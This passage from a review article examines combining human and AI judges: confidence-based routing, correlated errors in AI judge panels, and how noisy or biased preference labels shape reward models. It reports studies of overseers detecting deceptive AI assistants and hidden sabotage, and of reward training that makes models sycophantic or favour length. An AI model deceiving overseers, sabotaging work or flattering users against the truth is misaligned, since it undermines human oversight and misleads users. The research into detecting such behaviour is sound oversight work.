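The first reason Xu and colleagues give for the small gain is that the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever either judge has one, would therefore have reached about 78% accuracy. If the people's errors had been independent of the AI's, people would have been right on half of the AI's mistakes, or 15.5% of all questions. They were right on fewer than three in ten, because questions that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for people too.

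Second, the AI's confidence did not identify these cases well, especially in the three sources about deceptive assistants. On the 306 conversations about deception, every confidence measure the researchers tried gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. In the test questions, the AI was right on 14 of the 17 conversations it was least sure about (82%), compared with 73% of all the conversations.

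People could add relatively more on deception. They did slightly better than the AI on one of the three sources, at 83.3% against 81.7%. They tended to notice attempts to manipulate the user, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. But a router that relies on confidence leaves most of the AI's mistakes on these tasks with the AI, because the AI makes them confidently.

### Two answers to choose from, or part of the question

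Xu and colleagues also tested two ways of helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set.

In the first method, called top-2 assistance, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Single raters were right 38.3% of the time with this help, compared with 28.4% without it and 37.7% for the AI alone. Much of the improvement came from accepting the AI's right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. People also tended to settle on the first answer shown, even when the second was right.

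In the second method, called subtask delegation, the AI divided each question into about nine parts, answered the parts it was confident about, and asked a person for the rest. It then combined these answers into a final one. This helped on web searches, long texts and a set of very hard exam questions, but each gain was measured on 11 to 20 questions. Overall, the majority was right on 29.5% of the questions with delegation, compared with 35.2% without any help.

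On deception, delegation got none of the 17 conversations right, although yes-or-no guessing would have got about half. The AI had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. For a conversation about gardening, the parts were about gardening advice, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Routing did not improve accuracy with either method. Its best accuracy on all test questions was 69.3% with top-2 assistance and 69.2% with delegation.

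In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a larger project that Jain also led, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested modified versions of both methods on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI systems. To make raters less likely to accept the AI's top answer, they showed them up to three candidate answers in random order, without the AI's confidence. When the AI was wrong, the majority of three people was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw the candidates. There was a similar drop with the modified version of delegation, from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so part of the difference may come from who took part.

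These results fit the DeepMind finding that showing people evidence is safer than showing them an answer. Help that includes the AI's answers can make people more accurate overall but stop them from correcting the AI's errors, which is the reason to consult them.

### What the AI's confidence has to reveal

Routing works only if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI has low confidence. Even if the AI is likely to be wrong on those cases, people may be more likely to be wrong. In the DeepMind study, people did better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people did slightly worse than the AI even on the questions it was least confident about.

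| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on everything | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority's accuracy on everything | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI's accuracy on its least confident cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority's accuracy on those cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Share of cases in the least confident group | 15% | 13% |
| Gain from routing over the AI alone | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

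On the AI's least confident cases, people did better relative to the AI than they did overall, and the gain was similar in both studies. In the DeepMind study, they went from 7 points behind the AI overall to 11 points ahead on those cases, a gain of 18 points. In the other study, they went from 19 points behind to 2.5 points behind, a gain of about 16 points. The AI's confidence therefore seems to have been about equally informative in both studies, apart from the questions about deception. The main difference is that people in the second study were much further behind overall.

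If a signal picks out the least confident seventh of cases, and people's accuracy relative to the AI's is about 17 points better on those cases than overall, routing them to people can help only when people trail the AI by less than 17 points overall. This is a rough guide from two studies with different tasks, AI systems and raters. Similarly, in groups of doctors, weaker members helped only if they were not too far behind the best one. Routing can help with a larger overall gap than an equal vote can, because people judge only the cases where the gap is smallest.

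The number of possible answers also matters. Fact-checking had only two verdicts, so when people and the AI disagreed, one of them had to be right. On an open question, they can disagree and both be wrong. Among the very hard exam questions, for instance, the AI was right on 19% and people on 12.5%. Even if the AI is appropriately unsure about such questions, sending them to people achieves little.

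Shi and colleagues call the share of cases where the AI is wrong and people are right the opportunity, and the share where the AI is right and people are wrong the risk. Routing beats the AI alone only if it sends people more opportunity cases than risk cases, just as doctors who see an AI's advice improve on it only if they overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. If the risk is three times as large as the opportunity, a router must be more than three times as likely to send people an opportunity case as a risk case to beat the AI alone.

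In the study by Xu and colleagues, the opportunity was 8.9% and the risk was about 28%, or 3.1 times as high. The 122 least confident questions included 19 opportunity cases and 22 risk cases, about 22% of all the opportunity cases in the test set and 8% of all the risk cases. Opportunity cases were therefore about 2.7 times as likely as risk cases to be in this group, which made low confidence a useful signal but not quite strong enough to offset the 3.1 ratio. The router's small gain came from sending people only a few of these questions.

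A larger opportunity doesn't guarantee a gain. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the majority of three people was right on 62.5% of questions and the AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, on 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so a router had to favor opportunity cases only slightly to beat the AI. A perfect router would have reached 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, the best routing rule averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the people and the AI.

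As in the 2024 review of advised people, the researchers identified the better judge from the test results, which makes the benchmark slightly too hard to beat. But they also chose the best routing rule for each combination the same way, which makes routing look better than it would be in practice.

If confidence is a poor guide, a router could use the type of question instead. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were better at checking simple facts that a web search could settle and at spotting social manipulation, while the AI was better at chains of reasoning and at spotting sabotage hidden in routine work. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for the language model GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and either sent it to people or answered it itself. Averaged over the eight datasets, this routing was about one point less accurate than the model alone, a difference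 well within what chance could produce.

Results varied widely between datasets. On questions about different cultures, routing lowered the model's accuracy by about 7 points. On a set of conversations in which AI models sometimes lied, routing raised accuracy by about 5 points, but this was still 6 to 7 points below what people achieved by judging every conversation unaided.

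## A weaker human or a second AI model as the extra judge

Instead of routing each case to one judge, a developer with a strong AI rater might get a second judgment on every case and average the two. Observers and doctors gained from pooling mainly when they were about equally accurate, which suggests adding another AI model of the same accuracy. But a second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and a less accurate person who makes different mistakes may add more.

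### How much accuracy a different judge can give up

Suppose an AI scores answers from 0 to 100 and typically misses the true score by 10 points. A second AI also misses by 10, and its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the first AI's. A person typically misses by 13 points, but the person's errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the AI's. The formula for averaging two estimates gives these typical errors:

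- AI and second AI: √((10² + 10² + 2 × 0.7 × 10 × 10) / 4) = 9.2
- AI and person: √((10² + 13² + 2 × 0.2 × 10 × 13) / 4) = 9.0

Both averages are more accurate than the AI alone, and adding the person helps more than adding a second model, even though the person is the worse judge. An average of three such AI models would have a typical error of 8.9, so adding the person helps almost as much as adding two models. Giving the person a third of the weight instead of half lowers the error of the person-AI average to 8.6.

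More generally, let m be the error correlation between the two AI models, h the error correlation between the person and the first AI, and k the person's typical error divided by the AI's. In a plain average, the person is the better partner if

k < −h + √(h² + 1 + 2m)

The table shows the largest k at which the person still helps as much as the second AI.

| Correlation between the AI models (m) | Person's correlation with the AI (h) is 0 | h is 0.2 | h is 0.4 |
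|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| 0.7 | 1.55 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 1.49 | 1.32 |

A person can be as good an extra judge as a second model even when their typical error is up to 36% larger than the AI's, if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.7 and the person's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the AI's. If the models' errors are less correlated with each other than the person's are with the AI's, as in the top right cell, the person has to be more accurate than the AI to match the second model.

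### People and AI models judging photographs

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) measured how much people's mistakes overlap with those of AI models. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six image generators each produced a fake counterpart to every photograph. Four AI models judged all 1,400 images, and 136 people without forensic training each judged 10 real and 10 fake images.

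| Judge | Right on real images | Right on fake images | Average of the two | Accuracy on all images judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 57.8% | 78.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 53.8% | 76.9% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 32.4% | 66.2% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 32.2% | 66.1% | 41.9% |

The third column shows that on an even mix of real and fake images, the average person was less accurate than every model. People look like the best judges in the last column, but six-sevenths of the images the models judged there were fake, compared with half of the images people judged.

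The researchers then compared which images the models and people judged correctly, using the 999 images that all four models and at least one person had judged. The models' correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with one another, but human correctness correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 with any model's. Part of this gap is due to chance, because each image had fewer than three human judgments on average, and one person's lucky or unlucky guess lowers the correlation.

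All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, whereas four independent models that each caught 44% would all have missed only about 10%. Much of the overlap occurs because some image generators' fakes are hard for all the models. Even if the models' errors had been independent within each generator's images, all four would have missed about 29% of the fakes. The models each caught between 1% and 14% of the fakes from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, while people caught 48.5%. People also called 36% of real photographs fake, so some of their success came from being more suspicious.

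Tan and colleagues did not test any combination rule, but they counted how often the majority of each group was right when the other was wrong. On 18.8% of all images, the human majority was right and the AI majority was wrong. The reverse was true on 10.4%, and both were wrong on 15.2%. The AI majority was therefore wrong on 34.0% of images and the human majority on 25.6%. Always picking the correct majority when the two disagreed would have reduced the error rate to 15.2%, but in practice nobody can always know which one is correct.

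A more realistic rule would accept every "fake" verdict from the AI, since no model labeled a real photograph fake, and ask a person about the rest. With Gemini 3 Flash and independent errors, this would catch 85% of fakes instead of 58%, but it would also reject 36% of real photographs, because a person would judge all of them. On the study's images, the rule would raise accuracy from 64% to 82%. If only one image in ten were fake, it would lower accuracy from 96% to 66%. The person improves accuracy only if more than about 56% of the images are fake, and the threshold is higher if people tend to miss the same fakes as the AI. A person who makes different mistakes from the AI therefore helps only if the rule also keeps the person's many false alarms from overturning the AI's correct answers.

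### Panels of AI judges that fail together

Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on three collections of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. On the first collection, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39.

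Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. For n judges with an average error correlation r, it is

n / (1 + (n−1)r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2 effective votes. As n grows, the number approaches 1/r, so no panel with this correlation could exceed about 2.6. The formula does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on the judges' accuracy and on which cases they get wrong together.

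The panel's majority matched the best single model on the first collection, at 72.0% against 71.8%. It did worse on the other two, at 77.7% against 84.2% and 88.7% against 91.2%. Kohli picked the best model using the same questions, which slightly overstates that model's accuracy but is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone would have made the majority more accurate on the first collection. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

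People shared fewer errors in this comparison. Panels of ten simulated people, drawn from the hundred answers to each question, gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But the same hundred people defined the correct answers, so a mistake most of them made would not count as an error.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors to 0.46. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much. The correlation was 0.39 for two models from different developers and about 0.44 for two from the same developer. The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sharing a developer or a base architecture had a larger effect. It measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found that more accurate models do so more often.

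Judges built differently show a similar pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the errors of large language models correlate with those of decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, a literal reading of the scoring instructions, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference scores.

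Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closest to testing whether weaker judges help stronger ones. They had six frontier models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini) and five much smaller open-weight models choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Errors correlated at about 0.4 between frontier models, whether or not they came from the same developer, but at only 0.07 between a frontier model and a smaller one.

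The table shows results on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for AI raters, and 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

| Panel | Average judge, RewardBench | Majority, RewardBench | Average judge, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller models | 66% | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 90.0% | 68% | 67.3% |
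| All eleven models | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

Adding the five smaller models to the six frontier ones raised the majority's accuracy on both tests, even though each smaller model made about three times as many errors on RewardBench as the average frontier model. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, since eleven judges can't split evenly as six can. The researchers counted ties as wrong, and up to 5% of pairs were ties. Settling them by coin toss would have got half of them right, adding up to 2.5 points. That could account for the whole 1.5-point improvement on RewardBench but not all of the 4-point improvement on PKU-SafeRLHF.

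On RewardBench, however, the most accurate panel consisted of just the three most accurate models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the highest of any panel on that test, so a developer who chose judges only for independence would have rejected that panel. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, the mixed panel did best.

Mistakes in the reference answers can also make accurate judges look more alike than they are. Suppose two judges each disagree with the reference on 8% of pairs, and the reference is wrong in half of those cases. Both judges are marked wrong on the same 4% of pairs. Even if their real mistakes were independent, their measured error correlation would be about 0.48. To measure the overlap properly, experts need to recheck the cases where several strong judges disagree with the reference.

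### Why a second AI rater made essay scores less reliable

A judge's effect on a panel also depends on how much weight the panel gives each vote. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses 120 essays that 30 American college students wrote for practice versions of a Chinese exam. Half were stories about a series of pictures and half were replies to an email. Two trained people and seven AI models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every essay from 0 to 6.

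The researchers measured reliability, which is how consistent the ranking of students would be if different raters scored them on different prompts. A coefficient of 1 means the ranking would not change. With two prompts of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI models. People were the stronger raters by this measure, so this case raises the reverse question of when a weaker AI helps a person.

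One person with two AI raters was more reliable than three AI raters on both kinds of essay. On the email replies, though, one person with two AI raters was less reliable than one person with one AI rater. Each rater had equal weight, so adding the second AI cut the person's share of the score from a half to a third.

The study's variance estimates allow a rough reconstruction for a single email, assuming that people and AI models would rank the students identically in the long run and that human errors are unrelated to AI errors.

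| Raters | Person's weight | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Three AI models | 0 | 0.38 |
| One person, two AI models, equal weights | 1/3 | 0.54 |
| One person, one AI model | 1/2 | 0.57 |
| One person, two AI models, person keeps half | 1/2 | 0.61 |

Adding a second AI rater helps if its weight comes out of the first AI rater's share and hurts if it comes out of the person's. Averaging two AI models cancels some of their individual noise but not the patterns they share, and in these data the AI models as a group ranked the students quite differently from one email prompt to the next.

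Reliability measures how well raters agree with each other, not how close they come to a correct score. If every rater gave extra credit for length, the students' ranking would be stable but partly wrong. Shared mistakes can therefore raise reliability while reducing how much pooling improves a panel's accuracy. The study is also small, with only two human raters, and its AI models are older than today's.

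### How many people one AI judge is worth

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, compared an AI judge with different-sized groups of people. They had 36 people rate how well ten types of advertisement would fit at 31 places in a chatbot's answers, for 310 ratings each. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the group's average. For 29 of the 36 people, GPT-5 matched the average of the other participants better than that person did.

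Xu and colleagues also found that the average of about two people's ratings matched the rest of the group as well as GPT-5 did. Averaging more people brought the result much closer to the group's view, while averaging several AI judges brought only modest gains. They suggest that the AI models are less independent of each other than people are.

In a simple model, each person's rating is the group's view plus independent personal noise. If the average of two people's ratings has a correlation of 0.66 with the group's view, the model predicts about 0.81 for five people and about 0.89 for ten. GPT-5 is more useful than a typical individual on this task, but a developer who already has its ratings would probably gain more from adding a few people than a few more models.

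Advertisement placement is a matter of taste, so the group's average is the target by definition, and the study measures agreement with it rather than accuracy. On factual questions, a large group can be wrong together, as DeepMind's human fact-checkers often were. The participants were also similar to one another, mostly in being highly educated people in China, so a more varied group might give a different number.

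### When similar accuracy is the wrong criterion

Choosing a judge of similar accuracy makes sense when all the candidates' mistakes overlap to about the same degree, as they may have among radiologists drawn from one pool. But if a second AI model shares far more of the first AI's mistakes than a person does, the choice between them should depend on overlap as well as accuracy. The weaker person is then the better partner only within limits like those in the first table.

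For yes-or-no questions, a developer can check this without estimating any correlations. Suppose two equally accurate AI models vote with a third judge. As in the confirmation tree, the third vote matters only when the models disagree. Because the models are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements. The three-way vote therefore beats either model alone exactly when the third judge is right in more than half of those disagreements.

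For example, two AI models that are each right 90% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, disagree on 9% of cases. DeepMind's unaided raters were right on 67% of the sentences its AI was unsure about. A person who did as well on the disputed cases would raise accuracy by 0.09 × (0.67 − 0.50), or 1.5 points. A third AI model would be better only if it were right on more than 67% of the disputed cases. A developer can test both on a sample of those cases.

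In this example, both models are wrong on another 5.5% of cases, and the person can't correct any of those because the two models outvote them. Adding more AI models makes this worse if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the study of photographs, a person voting alongside the four models could not have changed the outcome on any of the 38.8% of fakes that all four missed. If models that usually fail together shared a single vote, the person would have a chance to correct them.

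## What mixed ratings do to a model trained on them

Developers who collect ratings for training want a model to learn what makes an answer good from thousands of ratings, so that it can judge or write answers no rater has seen. A single wrong label matters little if the other labels outweigh it. Whether weaker raters help depends on how many labels they add, whose labels they replace, and whether their mistakes tend in the same direction.

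### From ratings to a training signal

Developers usually collect preferences by showing raters a prompt with two answers and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, to predict these choices. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2.2 gives 90%.

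Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the collected choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices. With both methods, the language model learns whatever the labels favor, including the raters' mistakes.

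### Three ways to bring in weaker raters

A developer who already has labels from strong raters can ask weaker raters to do one of three things:

- **Rate the same pairs again**, so that each pair has several ratings to pool.
- **Rate new pairs**, so that the dataset grows.
- **Replace some strong raters**, usually to save money.

A rough calculation, not a published result, can compare the three. It assumes that a rater is equally likely to be wrong on any pair. A label counts as +1 if it picks the better answer and −1 if it picks the worse one. The labels of a rater with accuracy p then average p − (1−p) = 2p − 1, and this average is the signal. It is 0.8 for a 90% rater, 0.4 for a 70% rater and 0 for a coin-tosser.

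Over n labels with signal a, the evidence about what makes an answer good adds up to n·a. Each pair also has accidental features, such as its topic or phrasing, that push the model in random directions. These pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as √n. The evidence is therefore a√n times as large as the noise. For perfect labels this ratio is √n, so n labels with signal a teach the model about as much as n·a² perfect ones. If a developer mixes n₁ labels of signal a with n₂ labels of signal b and counts them equally, the same reasoning gives a worth of

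(n₁a + n₂b)² / (n₁ + n₂)

Weighting each label in proportion to its signal raises the worth to n₁a² + n₂b². A second rating of the same pair is worth less than a rating of a new pair because it repeats the same accidental features. If n pairs each have one rating of each kind and both ratings count equally, the pairs are worth n(a + b)²/(2 + 2ab).

The table starts from N pairs that 90% raters have labeled and brings in raters who are right 70% of the time.

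| Labels | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|
| N strong labels | 0.64N |
| Plus N weak labels on new pairs, equal weights | 0.72N |
| Plus N weak labels on new pairs, best weights | 0.80N |
| Plus a weak label on each of the same N pairs, equal weights | 0.55N |
| Plus a weak label on each of the same N pairs, best weights | 0.66N |
| Half of the N strong labels replaced by weak ones | 0.36N |

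Weak raters help most when they label new pairs. If a rater who is right 70% of the time labels the same pairs as one who is right 90% of the time, and their labels count equally, the dataset gets worse, because the two disagree on 34% of pairs and their labels cancel. Replacing strong labels with weak ones does the most damage. One label from the 90% rater is worth as much as four from the 70% rater, so replacement saves money only if weak labels cost less than a quarter as much and new pairs are easy to find.

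When a developer adds as many weak labels as there are strong ones, weighting them equally helps if the weak raters' margin over chance, b, is more than (√2 − 1) times the strong raters' margin, a, or about 0.41a. The same ratio applies to pairs of observers who share their confidence, since both calculations add two signals with equal noise. If the strong raters are right 90% of the time, the weaker raters must be right at least 67% of the time to help. That threshold rises to 70% when there are only a handful of weak labels and falls to 60% when there are eight for each strong one. With the best weights, labels from any rater who does better than chance help at least a little.

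### What random errors do in practice

Experiments that deliberately spoil labels test part of this calculation. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with eight billion parameters on comparisons in which raters had graded, on a seven-point scale, how much better one answer was than the other. They replaced a share of the grades with random ones and tested the model on two similar benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

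| Share of random labels | Worth of the dataset, by the calculation | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 56% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 6% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Accuracy fell far more slowly than the calculated value of the labels. This is plausible for a model that learned a lot about good answers before it saw any ratings, since it may need only a few good labels to apply that knowledge. The calculation can rank datasets, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a developer gains from a better one. Some category scores rose and fell erratically by ten points or more between noise levels, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

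*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment with two smaller reward models. The researchers randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The average gap between the two answers' scores halved when they had swapped 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for the other. Swapping a share q of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2q, so the signal halves at 25%, between the two measured values.

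The calculation leaves out a side effect of random errors. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. With half the labels swapped, the training data was pure noise, yet the model tended to score longer answers higher. Labels with many errors can therefore make a model rely on superficial features even if the raters have no preference for them.

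### Mixing human and AI labels

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of mixing in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They took 155,577 choices by users of Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs. Gemini agreed with the users on 68.1% of pairs. The researchers then trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, or on both, and tested them on 547 human choices between answers to sophisticated, specialized prompts.

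If the users' choices count as correct, Gemini's labels have a signal of 0.36, and the calculation gives the following values.

| Training labels | Calculated worth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 human | 45,000 | Best of the unweighted models |
| 110,000 Gemini | 14,000 | Poor |
| Both, equal weights | 46,000 | Better than Gemini alone, no better than human alone |
| Both, learned weights | 59,000 | Best overall |

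The match may be too good, because users surely make mistakes too. If they pick the better answer 90% of the time and Gemini's errors are independent of theirs, Gemini must be right 73% of the time to agree with them as often as it did. The unweighted mixture would then be worth about 65% more than the human labels alone, but it brought no improvement. Gemini may have been less accurate on the specialized prompts, or its mistakes may have been systematic.

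Driss and colleagues learned a separate weight for each training example. They trained a reward model, worked out how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors on 3,000 human choices about specialized prompts, adjusted the weights and repeated the process. Unlike a single weight per rater, this can keep Gemini's useful labels and drop its harmful ones. But the method also favors examples that resemble the target prompts, and it improved models trained only on human labels too. Part of the gain therefore probably came from giving more weight to relevant examples rather than from discounting Gemini's harmful labels.

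The researchers also added 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. With equal weights, these comparisons tended to make the reward model worse, especially when there were few human labels. In the calculation, adding 10,000 labels with no signal halves the value of 10,000 human labels but reduces the value of 100,000 by only 9%. Learned weights removed the harm in almost all cases.

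Another of their experiments is relevant to using a few labels from strong raters. It tested reward models on science, math and coding comparisons that qualified raters or verified solutions had settled. Loss here is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct choice), so a model that always gives 50% has a loss of 0.693. A reward model trained on all the Arena choices had a loss of 0.663, so it had learned little about the experts' standards from the crowd's choices. Learning weights from 6,796 expert comparisons lowered the loss to 0.557.

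Driss and colleagues then varied how they divided a fixed number of expert comparisons between training the model and setting the weights. For every total they tested, the best split used 250 comparisons to set the weights and the rest for training. A small sample of expert labels can therefore be more useful for checking everyone else's labels than as extra training data.

### Replacing only the doubtful labels

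Replacement is the most harmful way to bring in weaker raters, but in the other direction, from weak labels to strong ones, it can be the cheapest way to improve a dataset. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had an AI label every pair and then looked for the labels that were most likely to be wrong:

1. They trained a reward model on the AI's labels.
2. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores agreed with the label each pair already had.
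3. They kept the labels at the top of the ranking and flipped those that the scores contradicted most strongly.
4. They had people label some of the doubtful pairs, retrained the reward model on the improved labels, and repeated the process.

On two public datasets, this method matched the accuracy of a fully human-labeled dataset with 6–7% of the human labels. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of pairs and people correctly relabel 7% of them. Choosing those pairs at random raises accuracy to 81.4% and the dataset's worth from 0.36N to 0.39N. Relabeling only pairs the AI got wrong raises accuracy to 87% and the worth to 0.55N.

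The researchers treated the human labels as correct, which made people the stronger raters in this experiment. But language models trained on the corrected labels did better on later tasks than models trained only on human labels, which suggests that the human labels contained mistakes too.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) examines how a developer should divide a budget between many weak labels and a few good ones. On a budget of $65, one training method reached 75% accuracy when weak labels cost 1 cent each, but 54% when they cost 50 cents. On a budget of $4,097, it reached 86% at either price. Cheap weak labels helped mainly when the developer could not afford many good ones.

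### Weighting raters by estimated skill

Weighting raters helps only if we can estimate each rater's signal. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a rater who judges carefully on a share η of the pairs and picks at random on the rest. That rater's signal is η(2p − 1), where p is their accuracy when careful. Someone who is right 90% of the time when careful, but is careful on only half the pairs, is as useful as someone who is careful on every pair and right 70% of the time.

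*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a reliability between 0 and 1. A comparison counts in full at 1, has no influence at 0.5, and below 0.5 counts as evidence for the answer the rater rejected. Similarly, a rater who is right only 40% of the time has a signal of −0.2, and a developer who knew this could benefit from reversing the rater's labels.

Several methods estimate reliability without known answers. Shejole and Agarwal (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the crowdworkers' competence and the answers' scores together, and report that their algorithm withstands both spammers and workers who deliberately answer wrongly. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses pairs on which several raters disagree. Its procedure estimates the true preference for each pair and how often each rater reports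 it, repeatedly using each estimate to improve the other. Training then gives more weight to reliable comparisons.

Because these methods rely on patterns of agreement, they can give the least influence to the one rater who avoids a mistake the others share, just as ranking raters by agreement can. Comparisons with known answers, like the expert pairs Driss and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

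Raters may also disagree because they want different things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that annotators differ in values as well as in expertise and attention. It argues that the main difficulty is deciding whose preferences the reward model should estimate. Someone who likes short answers is no less accurate than someone who likes long ones, but a method that assumes one true preference would give less weight to the rarer taste.

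### Biases that raters share

The calculation fails when weaker raters make mistakes for the same reason. Suppose the longer answer is worse on 30% of pairs, and weak raters always choose it on these pairs but are right on all the others. They are 70% accurate, like the weak raters in the table. Strong raters are right 90% of the time on both kinds of pair.

In an equal mixture, 45% of the labels on the misleading pairs are right. A reward model trained on enough of these labels will therefore prefer the wrong answer on all the misleading pairs and end up 70% accurate. Trained on the strong labels alone, it would have approached 100%, because their random errors cancel out. Adding the weak labels helps if their errors are random, but here it greatly reduces accuracy. More labels from the same two groups would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answers.

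The weak labels do this damage only if they make up more than 44% of the total. If each weak label counts half as much as a strong one, 60% of the weight on the misleading pairs goes to the right answer, and the model learns the correct preference there, though with a smaller difference in scores.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose working conditions shift their preferences in a consistent direction. If they choose one kind of answer 53% of the time when a fair choice would be 50%, the reward model learns to score that kind 0.12 higher. The difference is small for any one pair, but training a language model to raise its score pushes it toward that kind of answer whenever nothing else separates the options.

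Mixed ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that the reward favors agreeing with a user's false belief when raters, on balance, prefer answers that agree over answers that correct the user. Training on that reward can then make the model more sycophantic.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports such biases in actual reward models. A preference model's choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations that isolated superficial features. The paper traces the biases to imbalances between preferred and rejected answers in widely used training data, and proposes adding altered pairs in which the answer with the superficial feature is labeled as worse.

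AI raters can pass on biases that their instructions discourage. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers according to the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive value. The researchers could see this because their reward model adds up scores for named behaviors, and they could correct it by requiring that undesirable behaviors never raise the total. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, which would have hidden the bias.

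Driss and colleagues prove that more data alone doesn't remove an error of this kind. In their simplified example, half the labels are correct and the other half are off by a small amount that depends on an irrelevant feature. A model trained on all the labels learns to use that feature, no matter how many labels there are, and further training on a few correct examples doesn't fully correct this. If training examples are instead chosen by how well the resulting model does on those few correct examples, the error falls to zero as the pool grows. The proof assumes that the selection finds the best possible subset, which their practical method only approximates.

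### Correcting a bias with a few trusted labels

Adding a few unbiased labels to a large biased set barely reduces its bias. Suppose an AI prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs, while people would prefer it in 55%. If the developer adds 1,000 human-labeled pairs, the combined rate is 69.9%. But if the AI also labels those 1,000 pairs, the developer can measure the gap of about 15 points between the AI's labels and the human ones, then subtract it from 70% to get about 55%.

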